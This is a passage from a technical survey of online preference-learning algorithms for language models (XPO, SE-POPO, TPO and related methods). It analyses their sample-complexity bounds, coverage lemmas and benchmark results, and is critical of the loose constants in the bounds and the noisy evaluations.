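exp(2C + C/β) · √(κ · d · T)

up to logarithms, where κ is the largest ratio of calibration to reference probability. With C = 1.5, which allows a reward range of 3, and β = 0.1, the exponential is about 66 million. The corresponding factor for XPO, e^(2R), is 403. SELM had no guarantee at first, and Zhang and colleagues later added one by following Xie and colleagues' proof.

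The XPO theorem also assumes that the algorithm minimises its loss exactly. The extra term makes the loss non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to minimise as β approaches zero, where deliberate exploration should help most.

### The first experiments

To test XPO, Xie and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in three iterations, using a preference model to label a large batch of comparisons in each. The baseline was iterative DPO with the same amount of data but without XPO's extra term. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers with those of a fixed opponent and the results are corrected for length, XPO had a win rate of 29.35% and DPO 27.33%. On Arena-Hard, a similar test with harder prompts, XPO scored 27.2 and DPO 24.9. XPO also avoided a small decline on grade-school mathematics problems, where it scored 75.97 and DPO 72.93.

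Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can shift the chat win rates by up to three or four points, so the differences of about two points could be noise. The results also show no clear saving in labels over iterative DPO. After two iterations, XPO scored 24.65% on AlpacaEval and 23.2 on Arena-Hard, both lower than DPO's scores after three. Their claim of greater data efficiency rests partly on a comparison with another model, trained on the best and worst of eight responses to each prompt. With a quarter as many generated responses, XPO came close to that model on AlpacaEval (29.35% against 31.7%) and beat it on Arena-Hard (27.2 against 23.1).

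Zhang and colleagues reported larger gains for SELM, which raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate by 16.24 points for Zephyr-7B and 11.75 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These figures compare each model before and after additional preference training, so much of the gain could come from that training itself. SELM also beat iterative DPO in direct comparisons, which are more relevant to the value of the extra term. Cen and colleagues also reported improvements from VPO on summarisation, multiple-choice science questions and chat benchmarks.

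### Why lopsided comparisons teach so little

XPO's guarantee still contains the factor e^(2R). For a reward range of 3, this multiplies the number of labels in the bound by e^12, or about 163,000. Xie and colleagues describe exponential dependence on the reward range as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model and note that all earlier guarantees for the model have it.

The factor comes from the flat ends of the sigmoid. Against a response with reward 0, a response with reward 6 wins 99.75% of the time and one with reward 7 wins 99.91% of the time. In 10,000 comparisons each, the first loses about 25 times and the second about 9 times. Almost all the information in the labels comes from these rare losses. Each response needs about 5,500 comparisons, or 11,000 in total, for the difference between their win rates to reach two standard errors.

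If the labeller compares the two responses directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 15 labels are enough to place this win rate two standard errors above one half. The direct comparison is more than 700 times as efficient, although the people, the responses and the label noise are the same.

Each additional unit of reward multiplies the number of labels the indirect method needs by about e. For responses with rewards 9 and 10, it needs about 220,000 labels, while the direct comparison still needs 15.

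XPO's comparisons become lopsided because the second response always comes from the reference policy. This does little harm early in training, when the current and reference policies are still similar. Once the current policy has improved, its response wins nearly every time, and the labels no longer distinguish a good policy from an excellent one. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) therefore treats the exponential factor as a real weakness of such algorithms, not just a result of loose analysis.

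How much this matters depends on how lopsided real comparisons are. Chen and colleagues point out that one response often strictly dominates another, for instance when a question has a single correct answer. But human error limits how lopsided the recorded preferences can be. If labellers pick the wrong response at random 5% of the time, no win rate can exceed 95%, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 3. A difference of 7 requires a labeller who errs less than once in a thousand comparisons. An automatic checker may be that reliable, but a person judging essays probably isn't.

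### SE-POPO: renewing the opponent

The XPO paper left open whether any sample-efficient online algorithm can cope with a large reward range. Chen and colleagues answer yes with SE-POPO, an algorithm that needs a number of labels that grows only polynomially with R. The Bradley–Terry model therefore does not make the exponential factor unavoidable.

SE-POPO runs a subroutine called POPO several times. In each run, the second response in every pair comes from a fixed *opponent policy*. The first run uses the reference policy as the opponent, and each later run uses the policy the previous run produced.

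Unlike XPO, which is optimistic about value, POPO is optimistic about win probability. It selects a reward function that fits the labels and whose optimal policy is predicted to beat the opponent often. The bonus is α times the average of σ(r(y) − r(y′)), with y drawn from that optimal policy and y′ from the opponent. Against an opponent with reward 0, raising the estimated reward from 6 to 7 increases the predicted win probability by only 0.16 percentage points, so the bonus does little to encourage exploration of a difference that the labels can hardly detect.

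POPO's guarantee also concerns win rates. Chen and colleagues add up, over T rounds, how far the policy's win rate against the opponent falls short of the best response's. They show that this sum grows like √(d·T), where d is the number of features in the preference model, plus a term for the KL penalty. The bound does not include the reward range.

A high win rate against a weak opponent doesn't guarantee a high reward, so the analysis needs a way to convert one into the other. Let y⋆ be the best response, y the policy's response and y′ the opponent's. Chen and colleagues prove that if r(y) − r(y′) is at most 1, then

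r(y⋆) − r(y) ≤ 20 · R · [P(y⋆ beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

The proof is by cases on the win probabilities. Since y's reward exceeds the opponent's by at most 1, y wins at most 73% of the time. If y⋆ wins more than 80% of the time, the difference in win probability exceeds 0.05, and the right side exceeds R, the largest possible loss of reward. The same happens if y wins less than 45% of the time, because y⋆ wins at least half the time. In the remaining cases, all three responses have similar rewards. The sigmoid's slope is more than 1/20 there, so a small difference in win probability implies a small difference in reward.

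With R = 7, the lemma bounds the lost reward at 140 times the lost win probability. If the opponent's response has reward 6, choosing a response of reward 6 over one of reward 7 lowers the win probability by 0.23, a ratio of about 4. If the opponent's response has reward 0, the same choice lowers the win probability by 0.0016, a ratio of 640. The lemma does not apply in the second case, because the reward of the policy's response exceeds the opponent's by more than 1.

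Updating the opponent after each run brings the algorithm into the range where the lemma applies. Suppose the best response has reward 7, the first opponent has reward 0, and each run ends with a win rate 5 percentage points below the best possible. The first run produces a policy that wins about 95% of the time, which corresponds to a reward of 2.9. With this policy as the next opponent, the second run reaches 5.6, and the next two reach 6.7 and 6.8. If the opponent stayed at reward 0, reaching 6.8 would require a win rate within 0.02 percentage points of the best possible, a gap about 250 times smaller.

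For the proof, it is enough that each run gains about one unit of reward whenever the opponent is still far from the best response. SE-POPO therefore uses about R runs and needs

d · R^7 · log(number of candidate reward functions) / ε²

labels, up to constants and logarithms. Converting win rates into rewards and adding up the errors of R runs makes the reward loss proportional to R³/√T. Squaring this gives R^6 labels for each run, and there are R runs.

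The next table compares this factor with XPO's and with the example of two nearly equal responses. Both factors omit the other terms in the bounds, including constants.

| Reward range R | Labels to distinguish rewards R − 1 and R against an opponent of reward 0 | e^(4R), from XPO's bound | R^7, from SE-POPO's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 230 | 163,000 | 2,187 |
| 7 | 11,000 | 1.4 trillion | 824,000 |
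| 10 | 220,000 | 2.4 × 10^17 | 10 million |

SE-POPO's factor is far smaller than XPO's, but both are much larger than the number of labels needed in the example, which grows only like e^R. R^7 stays above e^R until R reaches about 21. The theorem limits how the required number of labels can grow for very large reward ranges, but it does not show that SE-POPO needs fewer labels than XPO at a range of 3 or 7, because either algorithm may need far fewer labels than its bound.

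SE-POPO's theorem also measures a slightly different quantity, the lost reward without the KL penalty. It requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T, so the penalty almost disappears as the number of labels grows. The reference probability p of the best response affects the bound only through β · log(1/p), and log(1/p) is about 21 for a response with a probability of one in a billion. The main version assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features, which fits awkwardly with the nonlinear Bradley–Terry formula, but Chen and colleagues extend it to more general preference models.

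### What the SE-POPO experiments tested

The full POPO bonus requires new responses from the policy at every step of the optimisation, which Chen and colleagues found extremely slow. They dropped the part of the bonus that depends on those responses and kept

α · σ(−β · log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′))),

where y′ comes from the opponent. They prove that the simplification costs little when β is small. Like XPO's extra term, it lowers the probability of responses that the algorithm has already sampled. Because of the sigmoid, it has less and less effect once a response has become much rarer than under the reference policy.

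The experiments compared SE-POPO with iterative DPO and XPO by training Llama-3-8B-SFT in three iterations on UltraFeedback prompts, with a reward model as the labeller. The same reward model judged the answers on held-out prompts and AlpacaEval prompts. The last three columns come from the public benchmarks, which use a different model as the judge.

| Method after three iterations | Win rate, held-out prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench score | Average answer length |
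|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.37% | 91.30% | 36.10% | 8.28 | 2,257 |
| XPO | 73.01% | 91.80% | 38.23% | 8.21 | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 73.33% | 92.42% | 40.12% | 8.39 | 2,358 |

SE-POPO scores best on every test, but most of the margins are small. Chen and colleagues argue that public benchmarks are a poor guide to practical performance because their judge differs from the one used in training, and that tests with the training judge are closer to real use. SE-POPO leads DPO by only about one point on the tests with the training judge. Its lead is largest on AlpacaEval 2.0, the public version of a benchmark that the team also used to choose the size of the bonus. Xie and colleagues found that changing the random seed in a similar set-up shifted scores by three or four points, which is as large as most of these differences.

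The implementation also departs from the theory in ways that matter for the reward range. Both responses come from the current policy, and the reference policy changes after each iteration. The XPO baseline is implemented the same way, so it avoids the comparisons with a fixed, weak policy that cause its exponential factor. The experiment therefore compares only the two forms of bonus, and only for two iterations, because the team set α to zero in the third for both methods. The bonuses also made both models' answers about 4% longer than DPO's. Chen and colleagues suspect that lowering the probability of sampled responses encourages longer answers and that the full bonus would counteract this, but they could not run it.

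In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues tested the choice of opponent more directly by running iterative DPO without any bonus and drawing the second response from either the current policy or the initial one. After two iterations, both versions beat the initial model about 87% of the time. After three, the win rate was 91.24% with the current policy as opponent and 89.44% with the initial policy. The difference was more noticeable in the rewards, which hardly changed between the second and third iterations when the opponent was the initial policy but improved clearly when it was the current one. This fits the explanation that a policy learns little from an opponent it nearly always beats. Since neither version used optimism, the improvement came from more even comparisons alone.

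## 2025: what an imperfect reward model can contribute

XPO's extra term takes probability away from the reference policy's usual answers but doesn't indicate which other responses are worth trying. Developers often have a rough way to judge this. A reward model trained on comparisons in one language can give useful scores in another, and a large language model can judge which of two answers is better. For summaries, the ROUGE score measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by an expert. Huang and colleagues call such scorers *source reward models* and ask how to use them to reduce the number of human labels needed.

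All of these scorers are flawed. ROUGE gives a low score to a good summary that uses different words from the reference, and a judge model can give high scores to answers that people dislike. Training a policy to maximise a scorer's scores would optimise it for that scorer rather than for what people prefer, so Huang and colleagues keep the true human reward as the objective. In their theory, the scorers only influence which responses go to the labeller, and people's choices still decide which responses are good.

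The learner has W sources, each of which scores responses between 0 and R. The *source policy* for a source w is the policy that would be optimal under the KL-regularised objective if the source's scores were the true rewards. Computing it requires no labels. Its value gap under the true reward is Δ(w), which the learner doesn't know in advance. The smallest gap, Δ_min, is zero only if some source agrees with the true reward up to a constant for each prompt. A language model can also serve as a source without a separate scorer, because β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) defines a reward function for any policy π and any baseline policy π₀.

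### A source that is wrong and still helps

Suppose β = 0.5 and a source scores responses A, B and C from the running example as 0, 1.5 and 2. The source ranks them correctly but scores B half a point too high and C a full point too low.

| Response | True reward | Source's score | Reference policy | Source policy | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| B | 1 | 1.5 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
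| C | 3 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.72 |

The source policy is far better than the reference policy for collecting data, although it is not good enough to deploy. Its coverage coefficient for the optimal policy is 3.2, compared with 52 for the reference policy, because it produces C about 17 times as often. But it gives the mediocre answer B more than half the time, and its value gap is 0.38, about half the reference policy's 0.74.

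If the rewards of A and B are already known, estimating C's reward with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 100,000 labels when both responses come from the reference policy. It takes about 11,000 when one comes from the source policy instead, and about 4,200 when both do, partly because C is then often compared with B, whose reward is closer to C's than A's is. These calculations don't use the source's score of 2 as evidence about C. The source only makes C appear more often, and the labels correct its mistaken score.

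A source that ranks responses correctly can still give a poor policy, because the size of its scores relative to β also matters. A source that scored the responses 0, 0.5 and 1.5, half their true rewards, would have a gap of 0.40, slightly worse than the source in the table. Raw ROUGE scores lie between 0 and 1, and at β = 0.5 a source with that range can raise C's probability to 7% at most, however accurate it is. The theory allows any scores between 0 and R, so a badly scaled source simply counts as a worse one.

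### High value implies good coverage

A learner that knew each source policy's coverage of the optimal policy could pick the best one for collecting data. Coverage is hard to estimate, though, because it depends on the unknown optimal policy. The central lemma in Huang and colleagues' paper gets around this by bounding coverage in terms of the value gap:

coverage of π⋆ by π ≤ 1 + κ · (J(π⋆) − J(π)) / β,

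where κ = (x − 1)² / (x − 1 − log x) and x = exp(2R/β).

When x is large, κ is close to x. As a policy's value approaches the optimum, the bound approaches 1, which is perfect coverage. The learner can therefore choose the policy with the highest value and still collect labels that are informative about the optimal one. Exploration and exploitation normally compete in reinforcement learning, but here they favour the same policies.

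The lemma compares two measures of how far a policy π is from the optimal policy π⋆. The coverage coefficient minus 1 is the *chi-squared divergence* of π⋆ from π, which averages the ratio π⋆(y)/π(y) over π⋆'s responses and subtracts 1. The value gap divided by β is KL(π ‖ π⋆), which averages a logarithm over π's responses. Both are zero when the policies agree. A good response that π almost never gives carries little weight in the KL average but can dominate the chi-squared average. In the example, the reference policy has a KL divergence of 1.5 and a chi-squared divergence of 51, while the source policy has values of 0.8 and 2.2.

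Suppose the optimal policy gives some response a small probability p, while π gives it only p/ζ. This adds about p to the KL divergence, since π has to put the missing probability on other responses, and about ζ·p to the chi-squared divergence. Without a limit on ζ, a policy could therefore have a tiny value gap and arbitrarily bad coverage.

The KL penalty provides the limit. The optimal policy can give a response at most exp(R/β) times its reference probability, and a source policy gives it at least exp(−R/β) times its reference probability, so the ratio of the two policies' probabilities is at most exp(2R/β). Before training, the learner can enforce the same limits on other candidate policies by discarding any that break them. This never removes the optimal policy, which always satisfies the limits. The proof then applies two existing inequalities. One bounds the chi-squared divergence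 by a multiple of KL(π⋆ ‖ π), and the other bounds KL(π⋆ ‖ π) by a multiple of KL(π ‖ π⋆). The product of the two multiplying factors is κ.

The constant is the best possible for a given limit ζ, because in the rare-response case, with ζ in place of x, the ratio of chi-squared to KL divergence approaches κ as p goes to zero. A source with a small value gap can therefore still cover the optimal policy badly, although the lemma limits how badly.

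### The same idea without a penalty

Huang and colleagues use a bandit problem to show that the lemma depends on the penalty. One option has reward R, and all the others have reward R − 2ε. Without the penalty (β = 0), the optimal policy always picks the best option. A policy that always picks one of the others has a value gap of only 2ε, which can be arbitrarily small, but its coverage coefficient is infinite because it never picks the best option. A learner that relied on this policy because of its high value would never collect a label for the best option.

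With 100 options, a reference policy that picks uniformly among them, 2ε = 0.01 and β = 0.5, the optimal policy picks the best option only about 2% more often than any other, because such a small reward difference doesn't justify a larger penalty. The reference policy therefore covers the optimal policy almost perfectly. A policy that always picks a single inferior option incurs a penalty of 0.5 · log 100, which raises its gap from 0.01 to 2.3, so there is no reason to choose it.

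Earlier transfer methods for pure reward maximisation had to guard against such misleading policies. Huang and colleagues note that those methods typically make assumptions about how similar the tasks are, and balance the use of a promising source against further exploration through elaborate strategies that are hard to extend beyond small problems. With the penalty, estimating values is enough to guard against misleading policies.

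### How TPO chooses what to sample

Their algorithm, *Transfer Policy Optimization* (TPO), divides the T rounds of training into blocks. In a fraction α of each block's rounds, an ordinary online algorithm such as XPO chooses the policy, using only the labels from its own rounds. In the rest, a selection rule chooses either one of the source policies or a *distilled policy*, which TPO computes from all the labels collected so far. In every round, one response comes from the chosen policy and the other from the reference policy. After the last round, TPO returns a distilled policy computed from all the data.

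The selection rule compares policies by their estimated improvement over the reference policy, since preference labels reveal only differences in reward. For a source policy π_w, it first fits a reward function r̂ to all the labels by maximum likelihood. The estimate is then

(average of r̂ over π_w) − (average of r̂ over π_ref) − β · KL(π_w ‖ π_ref) + bonus,

where the bonus is 16 · e^(2R) · √(ℓ/n_w). Here n_w is the number of rounds in which TPO has used source w, and ℓ contains the logarithms of the number of candidate policies, the number of sources, T and the inverse of the permitted failure probability. If r̂ were exactly right, the estimate for the source in the example would be 0.36 plus the bonus.

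This is the same principle of optimism that XPO applies to reward functions. An unused source has an infinite bonus, so TPO tries each one at least once. As the labels accumulate, the bonus shrinks and TPO stops choosing poor sources. Huang and colleagues prove that if a source's gap Δ(w) is more than twice Δ_min, TPO uses it at most e^(4R)/Δ(w)² times, up to constants and logarithms. Each use adds Δ(w) to the regret, for a total of at most about e^(4R)/Δ(w). A very bad source therefore adds less total regret than a moderately bad one, because TPO can identify it from fewer labels.

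The bonus is much too large for practical use. For a reward range of 3, its constant is about 6,500. Even if ℓ were 1, a source's bonus would exceed the reward range until TPO had used that source 4.6 million times. For most of that time, differences between the bonuses would be much larger than differences in value, so the algorithm would roughly rotate through the sources. A practitioner could shrink the bonus, but the proof would no longer apply.

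Rotation could still give good coverage even if most of the sources were useless. If TPO divided its rounds equally between four sources and only one were the helpful source from the example, that source would supply a quarter of the data. The coverage coefficient of the combined data would then be at most four times 3.2, or about 13, far below the reference policy's 52. The three useless sources would waste most of the rounds and add to the regret.

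### Self-transfer

Source policies do not improve during training, so a learner that always sampled from the source policy in the example would stay 0.38 below the optimum. Its regret would reach 381 after 1,000 rounds, compared with 741 for the reference policy, and would keep growing at the same rate. TPO avoids this through *self-transfer*, which makes the distilled policy a candidate for selection alongside the source policies.

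TPO computes the distilled policy with RPO, Liu and colleagues' cautious offline method, which judges each policy by the least favourable reward function that still fits the labels. As Huang and colleagues adapt the guarantee, the distilled policy's value gap after T rounds is at most about

e^(2R) · Cov / √T,

where Cov is the coverage of the optimal policy by the mixture of all policies that TPO has used. The lemma bounds Cov in turn. If the average value gap of the policies used goes to zero, Cov goes to 1, and the distilled policy's gap eventually shrinks like e^(2R)/√T. XPO's own guarantee contains an additional factor √C_cov for the coverability of the candidate policies, which drops out here. According to the theory, a cautious offline method can thus get more out of an online algorithm's labels than the online algorithm did itself.

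TPO adds an optimistic bonus when estimating a source's value, but it estimates the distilled policy's value pessimistically. The bonus depends on how often a policy has supplied data, and the distilled policy has no such count because it changes each time it is computed. For the pessimistic estimate, TPO takes the improvement predicted by RPO's least favourable reward function, corrects for how much worse that function fits the labels than the best-fitting one, and subtracts a safety margin. With high probability, the estimate never exceeds the true improvement.

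The comparison is therefore biased against the distilled policy, whose value is estimated low while the sources' values are estimated high. If the distilled policy still scores higher, its true value is, with high probability, at least that of the best source, so its gap is at most Δ_min. The low estimate does no harm early in training, when the distilled policy is poor anyway, but it has to become accurate by the time the policy is good enough to surpass the sources.

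In the example, that moment can come early. Suppose again that the labels have determined the rewards of A and B. Any estimate of C's reward above about 1.6 then leads to a policy with a gap below the source's 0.38. Overestimates are less harmful, because even a policy that always gives C has a gap of only 0.5 · log(1/0.72), or about 0.16.

By the usual formula, it takes roughly 220 labels to put the estimate of C's reward two standard errors above the 1.6 threshold if one response in each pair comes from the source policy, and about 2,000 if both come from the reference policy.

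The share α of ordinary online learning protects against the case where all the sources are bad. The online algorithm supplies at least that share of the labeled data, so the data always cover its policies with a coefficient of at most about 2/α. By RPO's guarantee, the distilled policy is then nearly as good as the online algorithm's average policy, even if the remaining rounds contributed nothing.

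### The two stages of regret

TPO's regret has one part from the online rounds and another from the transfer rounds. With XPO as the online algorithm, the first part grows like R · e^(2R) · √(α · C_cov · t) after t rounds. The transfer part is at most, up to constants and logarithms,

Σ min(Δ_min, g_τ) + min(e^(2R) · √((1 − α) · W · t), Σ e^(4R)/Δ(w)).

The first sum runs over the transfer rounds τ, and g_τ is the guaranteed gap of the distilled policy at round τ. In each round, TPO incurs the gap of the best source or that of the distilled policy, whichever is smaller. The remaining terms are the regret from finding out which sources are good.

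Early on, g_τ is large and the algorithm relies mostly on the sources. Huang and colleagues show that, ignoring constants that depend on R, the transfer part grows no faster than W·√t while t is below W²/Δ_min². For t below W/Δ_min², this improves to √(W·t). The regret of ordinary online learning is about √(C_cov·t), so using the sources in effect replaces C_cov, the coverability of all candidate policies, with W, the number of sources. With four sources and a large language model, this could reduce regret greatly. It helps little in the example with three responses, because C_cov is at most 3 there.

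In the second stage, the distilled policy replaces the sources as the guide for exploration. The regret from testing the sources has stopped growing, and the overall regret depends on how quickly Cov approaches 1. Good sources still help, since less regret in the first stage means better coverage at the start of the second. But Huang and colleagues point out that self-transfer gives the same long-run result with no sources, so the specific contribution of an imperfect reward model is a faster start.

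The boundary between the stages is hard to express as a number of labels. For the single source in the example, W²/Δ_min² is about 7, which would end the first stage almost immediately. Restoring the omitted factor e^(4R) moves the boundary to about 1.1 million labels. The theorem describes how regret grows, and neither figure is an estimate of when a real system should stop using its sources.

To keep the online part of the regret small, Huang and colleagues set α to exp(−R/β). Under their assumptions, coverability is at most exp(R/β), so α · C_cov is at most 1. In the example, this leaves one round in 403 for ordinary online learning. At β = 0.1 it would leave one in ten trillion, too few to protect against bad sources in practice. The guarantee against bad sources contains a factor 1/α, so a smaller α weakens that guarantee while reducing the online part of the regret. The April 2025 version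 recommends a larger α when a good source seems likely, which appears to be a mistake, because a larger α means fewer rounds with the sources.

### How long "after finite time" can be

Huang and colleagues claim in the abstract they posted in April 2025 that their method's regret grows like √T over time, "independent of structural complexity measures". The abstract they published at the International Conference on Machine Learning that year omits this claim, but their conference poster repeats it for large T. The claim would be notable because known lower bounds rule out such independence when there is no KL penalty. Its practical meaning depends on two quantities that the notation does not show.

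The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of candidate policies, which Huang and colleagues suppress along with other logarithms. For rewards that are linear in d features, this logarithm is about d. The bound therefore no longer includes the factor C_cov, but it still grows with the size of the learning problem.

The other is κ, which the poster writes as a constant. For the source policy in the example, κ is about 163,000 and the lemma allows a coverage coefficient as high as 124,000, while the true value is 3.2. For the reference policy, the lemma allows up to 241,000, while the true value is 52. These bounds correctly rank the source policy above the reference policy, but they are far too loose to estimate coverage.

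This matters for self-transfer because C_cov disappears from the bound only once the lemma guarantees that Cov is close to 1. The average value gap has to fall to β/κ for the bound on coverage to fall to 2. The table gives this gap for R = 3 and the number of rounds needed to reach it if the online algorithm's regret were only √T, without any of the factors in XPO's bound.

| β | κ | Average gap at which the bound on coverage reaches 2 | Rounds needed with a regret of √T |
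|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 409 | 0.002 | 167,000 |
| 0.5 | 163,000 | 0.000003 | 106 billion |
| 0.1 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^−28 | 1.3 × 10^54 |

At β = 1, the wait before the improved guarantee applies is long but imaginable. At β = 0.5, ordinary online learning would already have reduced the average gap to three millionths before the guarantee applied, and improving on that has no practical value. The required number of rounds grows like exp(4R/β), while the factor C_cov that the guarantee eventually removes is at most exp(R/β). In the example's setting, the theorem therefore reduces the number of labels by at most a factor of 403, and only after at least 106 billion rounds.

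Huang and colleagues compare their result with the bound of Zhao and colleagues, in which the required number of labels grows only as 1/ε but also depends on a coverage coefficient that can grow with the number of prompts. They describe their own largest coefficient, of order exp(4R/β), as small and independent of the number of prompts. It is independent of the number of prompts, but it can be large, with exp(4R/β) reaching about 26 billion when R = 3 and β = 0.5.

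Self-transfer may still work well. A policy based on the correct rewards for A and B and an estimate of 2 for C has a value gap of 0.23, and its coverage coefficient is already 2.1. In this case coverage becomes good almost as soon as the policy does, tens of thousands of times earlier than the lemma guarantees. The proof covers even the worst policy within the limits, and the policies that arise in training may be very different from that one.

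Most of the looseness comes from the limit on probability ratios. The largest actual ratio between the optimal policy and the source policy is 4.3, whereas the limit is about 163,000. With 4.3 in place of the limit, the lemma's bound for the source would be 5.5.

An appendix to the paper contains a different bound, which none of its theorems use and which depends on the source's errors instead of the reward range. For a source r_w, it is the square of

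the average of exp(|r(y) − r_w(y) − b| / β) over responses y from π⋆,

where b can be any constant, since shifting all of a source's scores doesn't change its policy. For the source in the example, the best choice of b gives a bound of 10, much closer to the true 3.2. It follows that if a source's errors never exceed e after such a shift, its coverage coefficient is at most exp(2e/β). The example's source is off by at most 0.75 after a shift, which gives a limit of 20 whether the rewards range over 3 points or 30. This bound describes the value of an imperfect reward model better than the main lemma does. What counts is how large its errors are compared with β, so a source that is good enough under a strong penalty may be nearly useless under a weak one.

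TPO also rates each source by its average over all prompts. A reward model that is excellent for factual questions and terrible for poetry gets a single value, so TPO uses it for both or for neither. Huang and colleagues suggest choosing sources separately for each prompt as future work. A more immediate obstacle is that the selection rule requires solving several difficult optimisation problems that maximise one part of the objective while minimising another. In their language model experiments, they replaced the value estimates with win rates, which take much less computation to measure.

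## 2025: choosing among imperfect reward models by win rate

To choose a policy, TPO has to refit its reward function and rerun RPO on all the labels so far. For a language model, that means repeating compute-intensive training to choose which policy generates the next response. TPO also needs a policy for each source, so someone would have to train a separate language model on each source's scores before learning could begin.

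Huang and colleagues therefore designed a practical version that compares policies by *win rate*, the probability that the labeller prefers one policy's response to another's. The learner repeatedly draws one response from a source and one from the current policy, and counts how often the source's response wins. The same labels are used for training, so measuring the win rate takes extra labels only if the source turns out to be useless. After 400 comparisons, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points.

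### What a win rate reveals about coverage

Lemma 5.1 in the paper justifies this shortcut by showing that a policy that rarely beats a near-optimal opponent must cover the optimal policy poorly. The proof ranks all responses by their true reward. A policy that rarely wins mostly gives responses that rank below its opponent's, so the two policies have few responses in common. If the opponent is close to optimal, the losing policy also has little in common with the optimal policy.

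When the opponent is the optimal policy itself and p is the win rate against it, the bound is

coverage of π⋆ by π ≥ 1/√m,

where m is the smallest value that (γ + 2p) · log(1 + 1/γ) takes for any positive γ.

The lemma gives no upper limit on the coefficient, so a high win rate doesn't guarantee good coverage. The lower bound it gives is also weak. A coverage coefficient is never below 1, and the bound exceeds 1 only for win rates below 25%. The coefficient must be at least 1.18 at a win rate of 10%, and at least 2.7 at 1%. In the example with responses A, B and C at β = 0.5, the reference policy beats the optimal policy 16% of the time, which gives a bound of 1.05, while the true coefficient is 52.

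The learner doesn't have the optimal policy, so Huang and colleagues use the current policy as the opponent and rely on it getting closer to the optimum during training. If the opponent has a value gap of g, the bound becomes 1/(√m + √(g/(2β))). At the start of training in the example, the opponent is the reference policy and the added term is 0.86. A source would then have to lose about 99.9% of its comparisons before the lemma implied anything about its coverage, and even a policy that always gives the worst answer, A, loses only 53%. The lemma therefore motivates the choice of win rates but doesn't guarantee that it works.

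A more practical problem is that win rates ignore the KL penalty. Suppose a second source gives B the maximum score of 3 and A and C a score of 0. The table compares its policy with that of the helpful source from the previous section, which scores A, B and C at 0, 1.5 and 2.

| Policy, β = 0.5 | Win rate against the reference policy | Value gap | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 0.74 | 52 |
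| Helpful source (0, 1.5, 2) | 68% | 0.38 | 3.2 |
| Source that overrates B (0, 3, 0) | 70% | 1.00 | 1,900 |
| Optimal policy | 84% | 0 | 1 |

The source that overrates B has a slightly higher win rate than the helpful one, because it almost always gives B, which usually beats A. A learner that selected sources by win rate alone would therefore choose it over the helpful one. But it gives C only once in about 3,700 responses, so it is far worse than the reference policy for learning about C. TPO's value estimates would eventually show that it is a poor source, because they include a heavy penalty for its large departure from the reference policy.

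Huang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in an appendix. A second version of the lemma shows that a policy also covers the optimal policy poorly if it beats a near-optimal opponent almost every time, and they note that it can do this by moving far from the reference policy. They still prioritize sources with very high win rates, because these probably cover high-reward responses well and may be useful in practice.

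### Spending labels to find the best source

The practical algorithm starts with the reference policy and works in iterations. During each iteration, the current policy stays fixed while the learner collects labels on a large batch of prompts. For each prompt, the learner selects either a source or the current policy. At the end of the iteration, DPO or another method updates the policy on the collected pairs. The current policy replaces TPO's separate distilled policy.

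The learner doesn't know the sources' win rates in advance, so it treats the selection as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Like TPO, it selects sources with an *upper-confidence rule*, but it adds the uncertainty bonus to each source's measured win rate instead of an estimated value. In the usual form of the rule, the bonus after n uses of a source is c/√n, and Huang and colleagues set c to 1. The current policy would win half its comparisons against itself, but they set its win rate to 0.55 so that a source has to do clearly better than ordinary sampling.

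With these settings, the search takes few prompts. If one source wins 60% of the time and three others win 50%, the learner abandons each of the three after about 100 prompts. If all four win only 50%, it uses each about 400 times before its total falls below 0.55, which takes 1,600 prompts out of a batch of 10,000. The bonus in TPO's theory would have required millions of labels for each source. The search needs fewer mainly because it uses a much smaller bonus, for which Huang and colleagues prove no regret bound.

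Once no source's total exceeds 0.55, the learner goes back to ordinary online learning. Huang and colleagues summarise the idea on a conference poster as "Transfer from the expert until beat it".

Under the KL-regularised objective, however, a learner can reach the optimum without beating the expert. The optimal policy in the example still gives A or B 28% of the time to limit its penalty, so a source policy that always gave C would beat it in 62% of comparisons. The rule would then keep selecting the source even though the learner could gain nothing from it.

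### How the experiment used its sources

Huang and colleagues trained the language model T5-small to summarise news articles from the XSum dataset. They give its size as 80 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of the Gemma model that Asghari and colleagues trained without source models. A reward model based on Llama-3-8B replaced human labellers.

Two of the four sources, ROUGE-Lsum (a version of ROUGE) and BERTScore, compare a summary with the human-written one in the dataset. BERTScore compares them by meaning, using a language model's internal representations. The other two sources were the larger language models T5-base (250 million parameters) and T5-large (770 million), which scored each summary by the logarithm of the probability they gave it. Every additional word lowers that probability, so these scores tend to favour short summaries.

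Training a policy for each source would have taken a lot of compute, so Huang and colleagues used best-of-32 sampling instead. For each prompt, the current policy generated 32 summaries, and they kept the four that the selected source ranked highest. They added four more summaries from the same policy without any selection. The simulated labeller scored all eight, and the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries became the winner and loser for training. The source was credited with a win if the best of the eight was one of its four.

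A source can only choose among summaries that the current policy already writes, which limits how far it can extend exploration. Suppose that in the example with A, B and C, the model writes C with a probability of 1%. If the labeller sees eight ordinary samples, C has an 8% chance of being among them. If a source that ranks C highest selects from all 36 samples, the labeller sees C whenever it appears in any of them, which happens 30% of the time. For a much rarer response, even a perfect source increases the chance by a factor of at most 36/8, or 4.5, so a response with a probability of one in a billion would still almost never reach the labeller.

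The design also limits the damage from a bad source. Half the summaries the labeller sees are ordinary samples, so even if a source always excluded the best response, the learner would still have four of its eight chances to find it.

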